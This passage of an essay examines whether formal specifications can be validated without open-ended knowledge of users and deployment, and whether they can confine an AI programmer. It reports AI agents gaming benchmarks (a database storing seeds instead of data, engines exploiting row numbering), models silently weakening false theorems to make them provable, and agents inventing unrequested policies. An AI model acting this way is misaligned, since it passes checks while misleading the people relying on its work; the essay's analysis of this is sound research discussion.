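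The developers call their list of assumptions exhaustive, and argue that checking a few small, specific assumptions is far less work than checking thousands of lines of code. The list is persuasive as a description of what could stop the proofs from applying. But the kernel controls the translation of memory addresses, which can affect its own access to memory. The developers admit that readers have to trust them to have thought of every condition needed to keep that access normal. They also accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. A formal processor specification, like the one Reid tested for Arm, can make the hardware assumption more precise but cannot rule out a faulty chip.

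An exhaustive list of assumptions does not cover everything users want. seL4 warns that users may expect kernel behaviour that the proved properties do not capture.

### Theorems without users

Specifications in formalised mathematics can be checked with even less knowledge of users or deployment than those of any of these programs, because a theorem about numbers has no hardware, callers or customers. Lean can check the proof, so people only have to validate that the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant.

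People and models still write vacuous specifications. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a model trained to formalise mathematics received a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right value is 45, because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The model wrote a Lean statement in which x is a natural number. No natural-number power of 3 equals 5, so the condition never holds, and the statement can be proved even though the original step is false. Every specially trained model in the study silently changed statements in this way, and the models that were best at formalising correct statements did so most often. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of the graduate-level statements an agent wrote, but only 60.5% of all the statements were faithful.

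A checked proof can also accompany a claim that it does not prove. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard warned in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that such code needs tests before anyone relies on it. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on Mastodon, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the paper's main theorem, so assuming that it did would be the reader's mistake.

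*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which introduces a collection of formally stated problems, sorts unfaithful statements by where the fault arises:

- The English is accurate and explicit, but the formula does not match it.
- The English is accurate but leaves something out, such as a convention that specialists take for granted.
- The English itself is not what its author intended.

Faults of the first two kinds are errors of comprehensibility, because the formula doesn't mean what its readers think it means. The third kind can involve a mistake in the mathematics as well as in the wording. For Erdős Problem 978, several attempts to state the problem formally led to a refinement of the original. The error at Warsaw was different, because a formula could mean exactly what the engineers thought and still be wrong about aircraft on wet runways. Specifications that don't involve users or deployment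 avoid such errors of accuracy about the physical world. They can still contain errors of comprehensibility, which a careful mathematician can look for from the written mathematics alone.

The search can be quick when the statement is short and other people have reviewed it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody has to read those lines to know what they prove, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) gives this as the best reason to trust the proof, since people who fool a checker usually do so by proving a slightly different statement from the intended one. The definition also meets De Millo and colleagues' condition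 that the specification should not come from whoever needs the proof to succeed.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists the four questions that Buzzard had proposed for such cases. Only the first, whether the formal statement matches the informal one, concerns validation. The other three are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's core.

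### How much software is like this?

Galois calls naturally specifiable systems "a tiny and very unrepresentative niche". It bases this on long experience with clients rather than a count of systems, and people who hire a verification company may have unusually complicated systems. Galois also points out that the essay's list of naturally formalisable systems matches the list of verification's successes. Researchers probably chose these systems partly for their clean specifications, so the successes are poor evidence about other software.

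Keles similarly argues that the closer a layer of software is to the user, the harder it is to say what would make it correct. In Keles's analogy, a database is like a car's engine, which has a precise job and a simple interface, while a user interface is like the seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula.

On this view, a single application contains both kinds of software. A shop's website relies on a compiler, an encryption library and many sorting routines, all of which somebody could specify without knowing anything about the shop, but only the shop can supply its rules for discounts and refunds. The 123 libraries show that there are many components of the first kind and that general properties apply to much existing code, but not that anyone could write a *complete* specification for most of that code. Galois accepts that most systems obey some formal specification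 for a core part of what they do, but says that outside this core it becomes unclear what the system should do, or whether its designer should even care.

More specifications may become checkable with little knowledge of users or deployment. Galois notes that today's easy cases are easy only because of about fifty years of work on specification tools. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) reports efforts to verify major applications from end to end, such as the Signal Shot project. Signal, a messaging app, is a relatively favourable choice because much of its purpose is to keep messages secret, and cryptographers have had decades to define what that means.

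## Does checking a specification require an open-ended model of users, deployment and purpose?

A specifier who writes a shop's refund rules has to learn about the shop and its customers. If somebody could list every fact that matters, the specifier could check the rules against each one and eventually finish. The argument below is that no such list is available. It combines points made by Jackson, the AI researcher John McCarthy and the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, though none of them puts it in this form.

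1. People want effects in the world, such as a lift that comes to their floor.
2. Whether a program has those effects depends on facts about its users and about the place where it runs.
3. Nobody can list all the relevant facts in advance.
4. Picking out the relevant facts takes an understanding of what the program is for.

Therefore validation requires an open-ended model, meaning knowledge of users, deployment and purpose whose relevant parts nobody can list in advance.

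The first two premises come from the Jackson–Zave framework. On their own, they show only that a specifier needs some knowledge of the world, which a checklist might provide. The argument depends mainly on the third premise because it rules out the checklist.

### Why the list may never be complete

When a processor manual says that an instruction copies one register to another, Jackson sees no room for doubt about what the terms mean or whether the statement is true. Engineers built the processor so that people could rely on such statements. Nobody has engineered most of the machine's environment this way. An "unbounded collection of considerations" may bear on any statement about it, so a general statement may have any number of exceptions. The only formal part of the environment is the part it shares with the machine. For example, a keyboard's designers have already settled what counts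 as hitting a key, whereas people may disagree about whether one car hit another.

McCarthy had met the same difficulty while trying to write common sense knowledge as sentences of logic. A rule for when a rowboat will get someone across a river must state that the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken and fit each other. McCarthy observes in *Circumscription* that the rule soon becomes almost impossible to apply, yet anyone can still think of another condition. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

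The section *Missionaries and Cannibals* illustrates this with an old puzzle about getting six people across a river in a boat that seats two. Someone suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If the puzzle's author adds that there is no bridge, the same person suggests a helicopter, and then objects to the official solution because the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

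McCarthy's remedy was a formal rule that lets a reasoner jump to the conclusion that nothing prevents the boat from working except what follows from the known facts. This is safe in a puzzle, because by convention a puzzle contains only what its author has mentioned or implied. McCarthy says that at a real river the conclusion is only a conjecture.

An unlisted fact can undermine a proof's conclusion by making one of the listed assumptions false. The proof itself remains valid, because in ordinary logic adding facts never removes a conclusion. If E and S entail the requirement R, they still entail it whatever else is true. But an assumption such as "The car halts after another 8 inches" holds if the brake is not worn, the car is not overloaded, nobody has changed the motor, and so on. An engineer who writes it without these conditions is making the same sort of conjecture as McCarthy's traveller.

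Proof tools don't remove this difficulty. Crocker (2020), who develops such tools, recommends including a model of the physical system in the specification and proving properties of the two together. Crocker calls this conceptually simple, but says the problem is making the model accurate and complete enough for the proofs to be useful.

### The moonrise over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar station at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a large Soviet missile attack. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a formal specification and a proof would probably not have prevented the false alarm, because the designers' model of the world did not allow for the moon.

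According to Ray's official history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force required in 1957 that the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Somebody had therefore tried to list what might be mistaken for a missile. The moon was easy to leave out because it is about 240,000 miles away, roughly 80 times the estimated range of the search radars. *Reaching for the Moon*, Time's profile of the project's head, Brainerd Holmes, reports that the radars "worked up to every specification".

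The moon is familiar and its position is predictable, so a designer *could* have put it on the list. The incident alone shows only that nobody did. Later events are better evidence for the third premise. Engineers stopped the system from processing echoes from the moon, but then electrical interference from vehicles near the antennas and from maintenance test equipment caused more false reports. Once the engineers had dealt with those, satellites and their fragments began to set off alarms, and in July 1961 the engineers installed another modification. The Air Force had issued its requirement only weeks after the first satellite went into orbit. After each correction, someone might reasonably have thought the list was complete.

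*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) notes that some accounts of the moonrise alarm describe calm checks and others a sense of panic. Ray writes that staff treated the alarm as false because the system did not predict where missiles would land. Smith says that people also considered the political situation, including that the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. If so, they used a fact that probably no specifier would have listed as relevant to reading a radar signal.

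### How purpose decides what is relevant

Smith writes that a model fails to match the world "in indefinitely many ways", and that the moon mattered because that mismatch was a relevant one. A model for giving drugs to a patient includes the patient's weight but not their taste in music. A model of traffic can ignore the temperament of taxi drivers but may need to include bicycles. Smith mentions traffic lights that don't respond to bicycles, which contain too little metal for the detector under the road. Leaving bicycles out of the model would do no harm on a road closed to them.

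A designation is a rule for recognising what a formal term refers to. Nobody can tell from the rule alone whether it is adequate, because that depends on what the specification is for. Jackson's example is the rule "b is a bird", which may be good enough for the software of a children's zoo but is useless for a study of evolution, where what counts as a bird may be the question.

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, objects that Smith exaggerates the consequences of leaving details out of a description. Ladkin's example is that "my jacket is red" is true whether or not the speaker mentions the jacket's size or pockets. Ladkin is right that a partial description can be exactly true. But a specifier mostly needs statements about what brakes, drivers or customers will do, and a detail omitted from such a statement is often an exception to it.

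A more practical objection is that specifiers rarely have to work out what is relevant from scratch, because they can draw on standards and earlier projects. Berry, in *Formal Methods*, observes that people become more certain about what they can safely ignore as they gain experience with a class of applications. Zave and Nelson similarly say that general models of important domains are valuable because others can reuse them. For example, a specifier who follows a good standard for lifts benefits from what other people learned by investigating accidents.

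This saves a lot of work, but somebody still has to judge whether the new case resembles the old ones. The radar requirement probably drew on earlier knowledge too, since meteors and atmospheric effects are things that experience with radar would suggest. But the new radars were powerful enough to make another object relevant.

### Wants that stop at the interface

The first premise is false for some things people want. Someone who needs the greatest common divisor of two numbers wants a particular output, and Ladkin argues that people can rigorously establish that a mathematical requirement like this is correct. Compilers and cryptographic routines come close to this case.

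Smith's own example of a faulty specification supports Ladkin. The specification for factoring a number C requires two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. For 14, the user expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. Smith adds the condition that neither factor may be 1, and the program could now return −1 and −14. The repairs can end quite soon, although Smith suggests they could go on and on. If both factors must be whole numbers greater than 1, the only answers for 14 are 2 and 7 in either order. The specifier still has to say what should happen for a number like 13, which has no such factors. After that it is hard to think of another fault, and none of these repairs required knowing who wanted the factors.

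Zave and Nelson reply that even simple-looking outputs can depend on the world. A specifier who says that one date comes before another may have to consider the change from the Julian to the Gregorian calendar. A letter dated 5 May 1650 in London was written after one dated 10 May 1650 in Paris, because the English calendar was ten days behind. Software for a historian's archive has to allow for this, though a payroll program does not. Zave and Nelson conclude that without the domain, nobody can know what it means for a system to be correct. That conclusion is too strong for factoring, because people have already formalised its domain, arithmetic. The argument for an open-ended model therefore applies only to requirements that extend beyond a formal interface, which include most of what people buy software for.

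### Conditions of use and monitors

Even if the result depends on users, a specifier might not have to predict what they will do. Ladkin proposes a conditional specification of the form "if the operator does what the manual says, then the system and its environment have certain properties". The condition can be as precise as the rest of the specification, and Ladkin reports that parts of the Airbus A320's crew manual have been written formally. The same approach covers faulty equipment, with a specification of the form "either the hardware has failed or P holds".

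Adding the condition makes the claim about the system more accurate, but people benefit only when the condition holds, and Ladkin admits that guaranteeing that may be harder. The London dispatch system would have looked better on the assumption that crews always pressed the right buttons, but a specifier would have needed to know about ambulance crews to see that they wouldn't.

Writing down the conditions also brings back the problem of the list. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator under a contract meant to guarantee that the buyer will be happy with anything that satisfies it. The contract sets a temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a limit on power, a cost and a volume. A cold plastic bag might satisfy it, and so might a machine that flings out projectiles when someone opens the door. The contract is also too strong, because a good refrigerator won't stay cold if the customer puts a running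 toaster inside it, spins it at high speed or unplugs it. The supplier would call this misuse, but Smith asks, "how is use to be specified?" Real contracts work because people read them with common sense, which a verifier does not apply.

Engineers can have the system check a condition instead of asking people to satisfy it. In *Run-time Resolution of Uncertainty*, Welsh, Sawyer and Bencomo use "claims" to record assumptions that they cannot confidently verify at design time. The system monitors these claims while it runs. If a claim is false, the system identifies the affected goals and can switch to another way of achieving them.

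Monitoring can detect problems without a list of their possible causes. Suppose a lift measures how far the car travels after the motor stops. If the car goes 10 inches instead of 8, the lift can take itself out of service, whether the cause is a worn brake, a heavy load or something nobody had thought of. One measurement covers an indefinite number of exceptions, which deals with part of the qualification problem.

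But engineers can do this only if the machine can measure stopping distance, there is something safe to do when the value is wrong, and they have recognised that stopping distance matters. Measuring stopping distance would not reveal that the doors close too fast for passengers with walking frames. A monitor can detect a failure that people have described, even when its cause is unexpected, but it can't detect a kind of failure they have left out.

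### Finding out later

The third premise concerns what people can list in advance, but specifiers can often do without such a list. One reason is that a specification doesn't have to hold for ever. Jackson asks only that a designation work well enough for as long as the system is in use. In a system that records family relationships, for example, "x is the mother of y" leaves it unclear whether stepmothers count. "Genetic mother" is better, though Jackson imagined that genetic engineering might one day give a child more than one. Most systems built in 1997 didn't need to allow for that.

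Fewer exceptions matter when a system has a limited lifetime, but the specifier still has to predict which ones will arise. For example, babies have been born since 1997 with a small amount of DNA from a second woman. A family register from 1997 that is still in use might have to handle such a birth, while a short medical study from that year would not. The prediction is harder if the system itself will change people's habits, as Lehman's E-programs do.

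Staged deployment, which the London inquiry team recommended, depends less on prediction because people correct the system as faults appear. The warning system improved this way, and Wright says scientists had a reliable remedy for the problem with the moon within a few weeks. Smith accepts that people also trust and use most programs because they have proved fairly reliable in the place where they are meant to work, and that a proof is "at best added insurance".

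People can make corrections of this kind only if they survive the failure and recognise it. Smith's counterexample is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence system that the United States was planning in the 1980s. It was expected to need at least ten million lines of code, and nobody could test it in a real nuclear war and then improve it. Engineers could run simulations, but a simulation only tests the program against their model, so it would not reveal a problem with moonrise if the model left out the moon. The same problem, though less dramatic, affects any system whose first serious failure would be unacceptable.

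Even when a failure is harmless, somebody has to recognize it as a failure. Time reports that Holmes worked out at home, from a description over the telephone, that the moon had caused the Thule alarm. Holmes had no list of possible causes that included the moon, and so had to draw on open-ended knowledge. Staged deployment had postponed the need for that knowledge and made it much easier to use, because Holmes had to explain one set of signals instead of imagining every possible one.

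### A theatre booking system

Jackson mentions a theatre whose managers want no seat to be double-booked. A first specification might say that the system never sells the same seat twice for the same performance, but a program that sells nothing meets it. The table shows how a specifier might repair this and the faults that follow.

| Fault | Repair | What the specifier has to know |
|---|---|---|
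| The system can refuse every sale | Anyone who pays for an unsold seat gets it | The theatre wants to sell its seats to whoever will pay |
| Two people pay for the last seat at the same moment, so the system cannot obey both rules | Choosing a seat reserves it for ten minutes, and only that customer can pay for it | How long people take to pay, and that some give up without saying so |
| The theatre cannot resell a returned ticket | Each seat has at most one *valid* ticket at a time | People change their plans, and may keep a printed copy of a cancelled ticket |
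| The theatre postpones a performance and sells the seats again for the new date | Tickets for the old date remain valid for the new one unless the customer asks for a refund | What ticket holders expect, and how many cannot come on the new date |

The first repair requires only knowledge that most people would call common sense. The second also requires knowing how customers behave, because the ten-minute limit has to suit them. If the limit is too short, people lose their seats while looking for a bank card, but with no limit at all, one person who wanders off can keep a seat empty all evening.

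The fourth fault concerns designation, like Jackson's question of what counts as a flight. Suppose the theatre moves Friday's show to Saturday. If "performance" refers to a date, Saturday's is a new performance and all its seats are unsold. The system can sell seat A5 again without breaking any rule, and two people will arrive with valid tickets for it. If "performance" refers to the show that the audience paid to see, the original rule forbids the second sale, even though its formula is unchanged.

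The managers in Jackson's example also want the system to allocate the best seats at each price first. Suppose the free seats at one price, from best to worst, are A5, A9, B4, B5, B6 and B7. A family asks for four seats, and the rule gives them A5, A9, B4 and B5, which are in three separate places. They would almost certainly prefer B4 to B7. To correct this, the specifier has to overrule the managers' explicit request, which requires understanding why they made it. The managers presumably wanted to please people who book early, and this family booked early.

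Unlike in the factoring example, the list of faults here shows no sign of ending. Experienced box-office staff would know about all the faults so far, and a theatre that buys an established booking system benefits from that knowledge. But some theatres that reopened in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, had to leave seats empty between groups of customers, so the rule that anyone who pays for an unsold seat gets it was too strong. Few people writing a specification in 2015 would have listed this requirement, and they would have been right not to spend much time on it.

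They could also have prepared for it by letting staff withdraw any seat from sale. The specifier only has to realise that staff will sometimes have good reasons that nobody has anticipated, which takes no knowledge of pandemics. But this weakens the guarantee, which then covers only the seats that staff have not withdrawn. If staff withdraw every seat, the system again meets its specification by selling nothing, so the theatre has to rely on them not to do that. Smith describes the same dilemma for larger systems, where designers can exclude human intervention to be more confident about what the system will do, or allow it so that people can repair mistakes.

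### Three conclusions of different strength

The claim that validation needs an open-ended model could mean three things. The weakest is that validation requires some knowledge of the world. The first two premises are enough to support this for any requirement that concerns anything beyond a formal interface. For example, even the rule that the theatre should sell tickets comes from knowing what theatres are for.

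The evidence supports a stronger claim, that nobody can know beforehand that the list of relevant facts is complete. The qualification problem, the warning system and the theatre do not prove that every list has a gap that matters. A specification for a small, short-lived system with many predecessors may well cover everything that happens. But its specifier could not be certain of that in advance, and would have less reason for confidence with a new kind of system.

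The premises do not support the strongest claim, that the knowledge needed has no limit. Any list may omit a relevant fact, but a specifier does not therefore have to know infinitely many facts. McCarthy's published claim is also more modest, as he refers to "an impractical and implausible number of qualifications". A theatre that uses a booking system for ten years will meet a finite number of surprises, and staff can handle many of them without changing the specification.

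The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in a column that egdaylight quotes, writes that complete discrete mathematical models of complex physical systems do not exist. If validation required complete knowledge, nobody could validate the specification of a lift. People need to be able to recognise that a new fact matters when they meet it or think of it. Holmes could do this in 1960 with limited knowledge, mainly of how the radar worked, what it was supposed to detect and what else was in the sky.

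## Does a formal specification confine the programmer's task, or move the open part to the specifier?

Whoever validates a specification has to recognise relevant facts about the world that nobody listed in advance. The programmer who receives the finished specification may not need to do this. If so, a project could assign the open-ended work to one party and the programming to another.

Writers on AI safety care about this division because the programmer may be an AI system that nobody has good reason to trust. A system that knows what people want and how they behave could use that knowledge to mislead them, but one that only searches for a program to satisfy a given formula might need no model of people. In *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, Eric Drexler compares this search with learning to play Go. In both, the criterion of success is exact, and the system can undo a bad move and try another,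 losing only time. A small, simple proof checker checks the result, so nobody has to trust the system that found it, though the specification still has to be right.

The main objection is that this only moves the difficulty. Benjamin Livshits, a computer scientist, argues in *The Specification Spectrum* that formal proof shifts the burden of precision to the specification. For a messy real-world application, Livshits adds, the specification is often longer and harder to write than the program. The objection can be set out as an argument:

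1. A program does what people want only if somebody has decided, for each choice that matters to them, which way it should go.
2. A proof shows that the program respects the decisions in the specification, but adds no new ones.
3. Making these decisions takes an open-ended model of users, deployment and purpose, at least when the requirement reaches beyond a formal interface.

Therefore the programmer can do without such a model only to the extent that the specifier has already used one. The two can divide the work this way, but we should expect trouble wherever the specifier has left a decision open.

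### What the programmer still has to know

Jackson intended the division. A specification, on Jackson's definition, gives the programmer enough information to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". To make this possible, Jackson requires that every specification reduce to instructions of two forms:

- whenever c is true, cause e to happen within time t;
- whenever c is true, do not let e happen.

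Here e is an event that the machine controls, and the machine can compute whether c is true from the signals it has exchanged so far. "When the sensor at the chosen floor comes on, switch off the motor within 10 milliseconds" has the right form. "Stop the car before the passengers lose patience" does not, because the machine can't detect patience. The specifier has to replace that condition with a time limit, and needs to know something about passengers to choose one.

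The programmer still has to know the specification language, the programming language, useful algorithms, ways to construct proofs, and facts about the computer, such as whether it is fast enough to respond within 10 milliseconds. None of this knowledge is about people, though some of it is open-ended, because nobody can list every idea that might help to prove a theorem.

The separation works well for lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster. After each change, Lean checked a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a program written in Rust. Other libraries were faster than lean-zip, however,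 and lean-zip used more memory.

The agents didn't need to know whose files these were or what was in them. But the proved property would not have been enough, since a program that leaves every file unchanged also returns the original. Somebody had to add the aims of making files smaller and working quickly, and somebody with a small computer might also want a memory limit.

### The database that did not store its data

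The separation is harder to maintain when the programmer has aims like speed, because a programmer pursuing them will use any freedom the requirements leave. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a system in which AI agents write a database from scratch for a particular use. The databases are key-value stores, in which a user saves a value under a key and later retrieves it with that key. After about 12 rounds without progress, Jitskit reported a sixfold rise in speed. The increase surprised a human reviewer, who read the code.

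The benchmark computed each value from its key and a small seed. The new program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on each request. It returned the right bytes, so it passed the correctness tests, but it would have been useless to anyone with data of their own. A typical workload in the paper has 250 million values of 100 bytes each. Storing the values takes 25 GB, while the seeds take 4 GB and fit much more easily in memory.

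The agents worked from structured descriptions called "spec cards" and a set of tests, and nobody tried to prove the program correct, so no formal specification failed here. A formal rule that a read returns the last value written, *whatever that value is*, would have ruled out the program.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by much the same team, traces the failure to two gaps. The requirements did not state that the database must keep arbitrary values, and the test data were predictable in a way that real data are not. The second explanation seems stronger, because a sample card in the original paper requires a read to return the last value written. If the card for this run did too, the tests failed to enforce it.

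Proof would not remove every problem of this kind. The blog post *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) discusses formally verified database engines written by AI agents. Their developers reported speeds 22 to 61 times those of two established engines. According to the post, some of the code gives correct answers for every database but gains speed by exploiting the way the benchmark's data generator numbers its rows. The proof covered the correctness of the answers, but the speed still depended on a benchmark that may not resemble real data.

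Whether such a shortcut is a fault can depend entirely on the deployment, so the programmer can't tell by studying the code. Another Jitskit program used each key directly as a position in a table. This worked because the keys in the test data were closely packed whole numbers, but with most real keys, such as text, it would have silently returned wrong data. Liu and colleagues point out that if the real keys will also be closely packed whole numbers, the specifier should write this down, and the same code becomes a legitimate way to save time.

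*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) reports a similar case from an AI system that designed protocols for keeping servers in agreement. It sent the same request over two connections to one destination and used whichever copy arrived first. The researchers removed the trick and concluded that deciding which requirements make an experiment meaningful still takes domain knowledge.

These stories may give a misleading picture of how AI programmers usually fail. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on long tasks, found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the parts of a program passed their own tests but failed in combination. In a database task, for instance, agents wrote separate code for each type of query, and the pieces did not work together. The requirements already covered such combinations, so trying to prove that the program met them could have exposed the fault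 without anyone learning more about users.

### Decisions that the specifier left open

Suppose a clinic specifies that every patient who asks for an appointment gets one within 14 days. One program gives the earliest free appointment to whoever asked first. Another processes each day's requests in alphabetical order, so patients named Young usually wait longer than those named Adams. Both can meet the specification. A programmer with no understanding of people might choose the second because its code is shorter, while one who understood patients would choose the first or ask the clinic.

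A programmer's unstated knowledge can make up for a weak specification. Engineers who built flight guidance systems had correctly handled exceptions that no specification mentioned, and Krentsel and colleagues think a human expert would probably have rejected the database that stored nothing, however well it scored. Confining the programmer raises the standard the specification has to meet, because the specifier can no longer rely on that knowledge and must allow for a programmer who may exploit any omission.

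An AI programmer may also fill a gap with a rule that nobody wanted. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that invents a policy of silently dropping duplicate refund requests. If the specification doesn't mention duplicates, a proof that the code meets it won't reveal the invented policy.

The programmer's failure reveals other omissions. One of Liu and colleagues' spec cards gave a database a memory budget of 8 GB. The first workable program used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test starting. The card's author had assumed that any reasonable program would leave some memory free. After the researchers added a field for spare memory to the card, the same agent left about 15% unused.

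A contradiction between two rules is harder to resolve than a missing number, because someone who knows what the rules are for has to decide which one should take precedence.

These exchanges also give the programmer some influence over the specification, because reporting that a clause is impossible to meet may get it removed. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. A project can guard against this by letting only the specifier change the specification and by asking the programmer to support any claim of impossibility with a machine-checkable proof.

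### When the specifier is also an AI system

Drexler accepts that specifications are a bottleneck and suggests three ways around it. The table lists the work Drexler thinks each would leave for people.

| What the specification covers | Where it comes from | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Properties that everyone wants | General rules, such as "the program does not crash" | Approximately nil |
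| A replacement for existing software | The behaviour of the current software | Potentially small |
| New functions | Discussion between users and AI systems | Exploring and choosing options |

The first estimate is reasonable for software crashes and tampering. It is too low for another of Drexler's examples, that flight control software should never command an aircraft to crash. Everybody wants this, but a specifier needs a model of the aircraft, the runway and the weather to express it as a condition on the software's signals. A false assumption in such a model contributed to the accident at Warsaw.

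For new functions, Drexler imagines AI systems that help users explore what they want. These systems would take account of obvious preferences that users had not mentioned, point out unintended consequences and show simulated behaviour. Users would then not have to read masses of formal text. But an AI system can give this help well only if it has a rich model of people, which is the knowledge that the programmer was supposed to do without. If a company uses the same language model to help with the specification and to write the program, the system that writes the program still has that knowledge, even though the two tasks are separate.

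Krentsel and colleagues consider two ways an AI specifier might replace people's judgement altogether. A system that learns from people's past judgements may agree with all of them and still differ from people on the next case. A system with explicit rules would have to capture how people use knowledge they can't put into words, and how they change their minds. Krentsel and colleagues call this a "human simulator" and regard it as an open problem.

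They also argue that AI agents lack the *authority* to define what people want. Better predictions would not remove this objection. One of their examples is whether deleted files should stay deleted after a backup is restored. An agent might correctly guess what most customers prefer, but the company running the storage service is still responsible for the policy.

Current AI systems have trouble specifying even software that already exists. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that coordinates its servers through a protocol called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but bore little relation to Etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code. A model can inspect existing code, unlike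 a user's wishes.

### What a project gains by moving the problem

Even if a formal specification only moves the open-ended part of the work to the specifier, the project may be better off. A reviewer of lean-zip can understand the rule about compressing and decompressing in a minute, and doesn't have to reread the program each time an agent rewrites it. This saves more work with every new version, but it saves less if the specification is as long as the program, as Livshits expects for many applications, or if people keep changing what they want.

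Moving the open part to the specifier can also keep decisions about purpose with people who are accountable for them. Krentsel and colleagues expect these people's attention to become the scarce resource as programming gets cheaper, so they want AI agents to settle routine matters and refer only the rest to them. An agent that has processed thousands of refunds below $100 should ask a person about its first refund of more than $1,000. If nobody is available, it should take only reversible actions.

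A third gain is that the programmer needs less information, which matters most if the programmer is not trustworthy. Drexler proposes using formal methods to limit what information passes between AI systems and how much of it each system keeps. A programmer could receive the formula, a description of the computer and a proof checker, but no customer data and no network connection. Someone could also replace revealing names like "patient" and "refund" with p and q, since the proof does not depend on them.

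This would hide a particular deployment from the programmer, but current language models have already learned a lot about people in general from their training text. A model trained only on mathematics and uncommented code would know less about people, though it might also be a worse programmer.

The finished program needs limits too. A program can meet a specification that covers only the answers it gives its user and still send the user's data somewhere else. To accept code from a programmer they distrust, people have to specify everything the program may do to the outside world, or run it where it can't affect much. Krentsel and colleagues recommend treating all code from AI agents as possibly compromised. They would isolate it, release it to a few users at first, and be ready to withdraw it.

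### Proposals for proofs about AI systems

Some AI safety researchers want to apply the same approach to AI systems that act in the physical world. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), a talk by the maintainer of a widely used testing tool, summarises it as having three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI system safe according to both. In Jackson's scheme, the world model corresponds roughly to the environment assumptions E, and the safety specification to the requirement R.

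Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach to the problem has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. A further objection is that even a language model with only a few billion parameters is far too large for existing verification tools.

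Supporters have a good answer to the point about size, which is to have the AI system write an ordinary program with a proof, and check those instead of the system itself. They can also ask for a proven limit on the probability of harm, which is easier to defend than certainty.

The accuracy of the world model is harder to settle. Supporters can point out that engineers use approximate models to build bridges that stand for a century, and that a computer could check whether a new design follows the same rules. But those rules have mostly guided people who wanted their bridges to stand. A designer looking for a bridge that obeys every rule and still collapses might well find one. An AI system under pressure to improve a score can similarly search for gaps in a set of rules without any intent to harm, as the agents did with the database benchmark.

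A proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro illustrates how the difficulty moves. As Hatfield-Dodds describes it, DNA synthesis machines would have to formally verify that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds considers this hopelessly beyond current biology, since biologists don't know what much of human DNA does. A more modest rule would require machines to refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approved body. Engineers could specify this rule precisely and perhaps prove that the machine's software obeys it. The approved body would then have to decide which sequences are safe. This would be an improvement if the body's biologists are careful and nobody can steal its keys, but the proof would not show that the signed sequences are safe.

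Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, think that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They also value formalisation as a way to find bugs, even when it doesn't prove a program correct. They cite an engineer at Anthropic who asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 proposed code changes, which fixed bugs and timing errors.

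### Does modelling users mean planning to change the world?

Modelling people is different from planning to influence them, so an AI specifier that needs a model of people does not necessarily need the ability that worried safety researchers about the programmer. A system that predicts whether a customer would accept a refund in vouchers has a model of the customer. It becomes a planner when it chooses its outputs for their expected effects, for example by wording the offer so that the customer gives up the cash.

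The difference can show in how a specifier chooses its questions. TiCoder asks about the test that splits the candidate programs most evenly, a rule that favours neither answer. A system rewarded for getting specifications approved quickly would have an incentive to ask questions that steer users towards whatever is easiest to prove. Users may form new wishes as they answer either system's questions, but only the second system benefits from steering them in a particular direction.

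Hatfield-Dodds argues that this kind of separation is unstable. Someone can ask a system which action would be best and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. A trivial loop that keeps asking and carries out each answer then turns the tool into an agent. This is a strong reason not to rely on people to leave a capable model unconnected, but it doesn't mean that every system with a model of people is already planning something.

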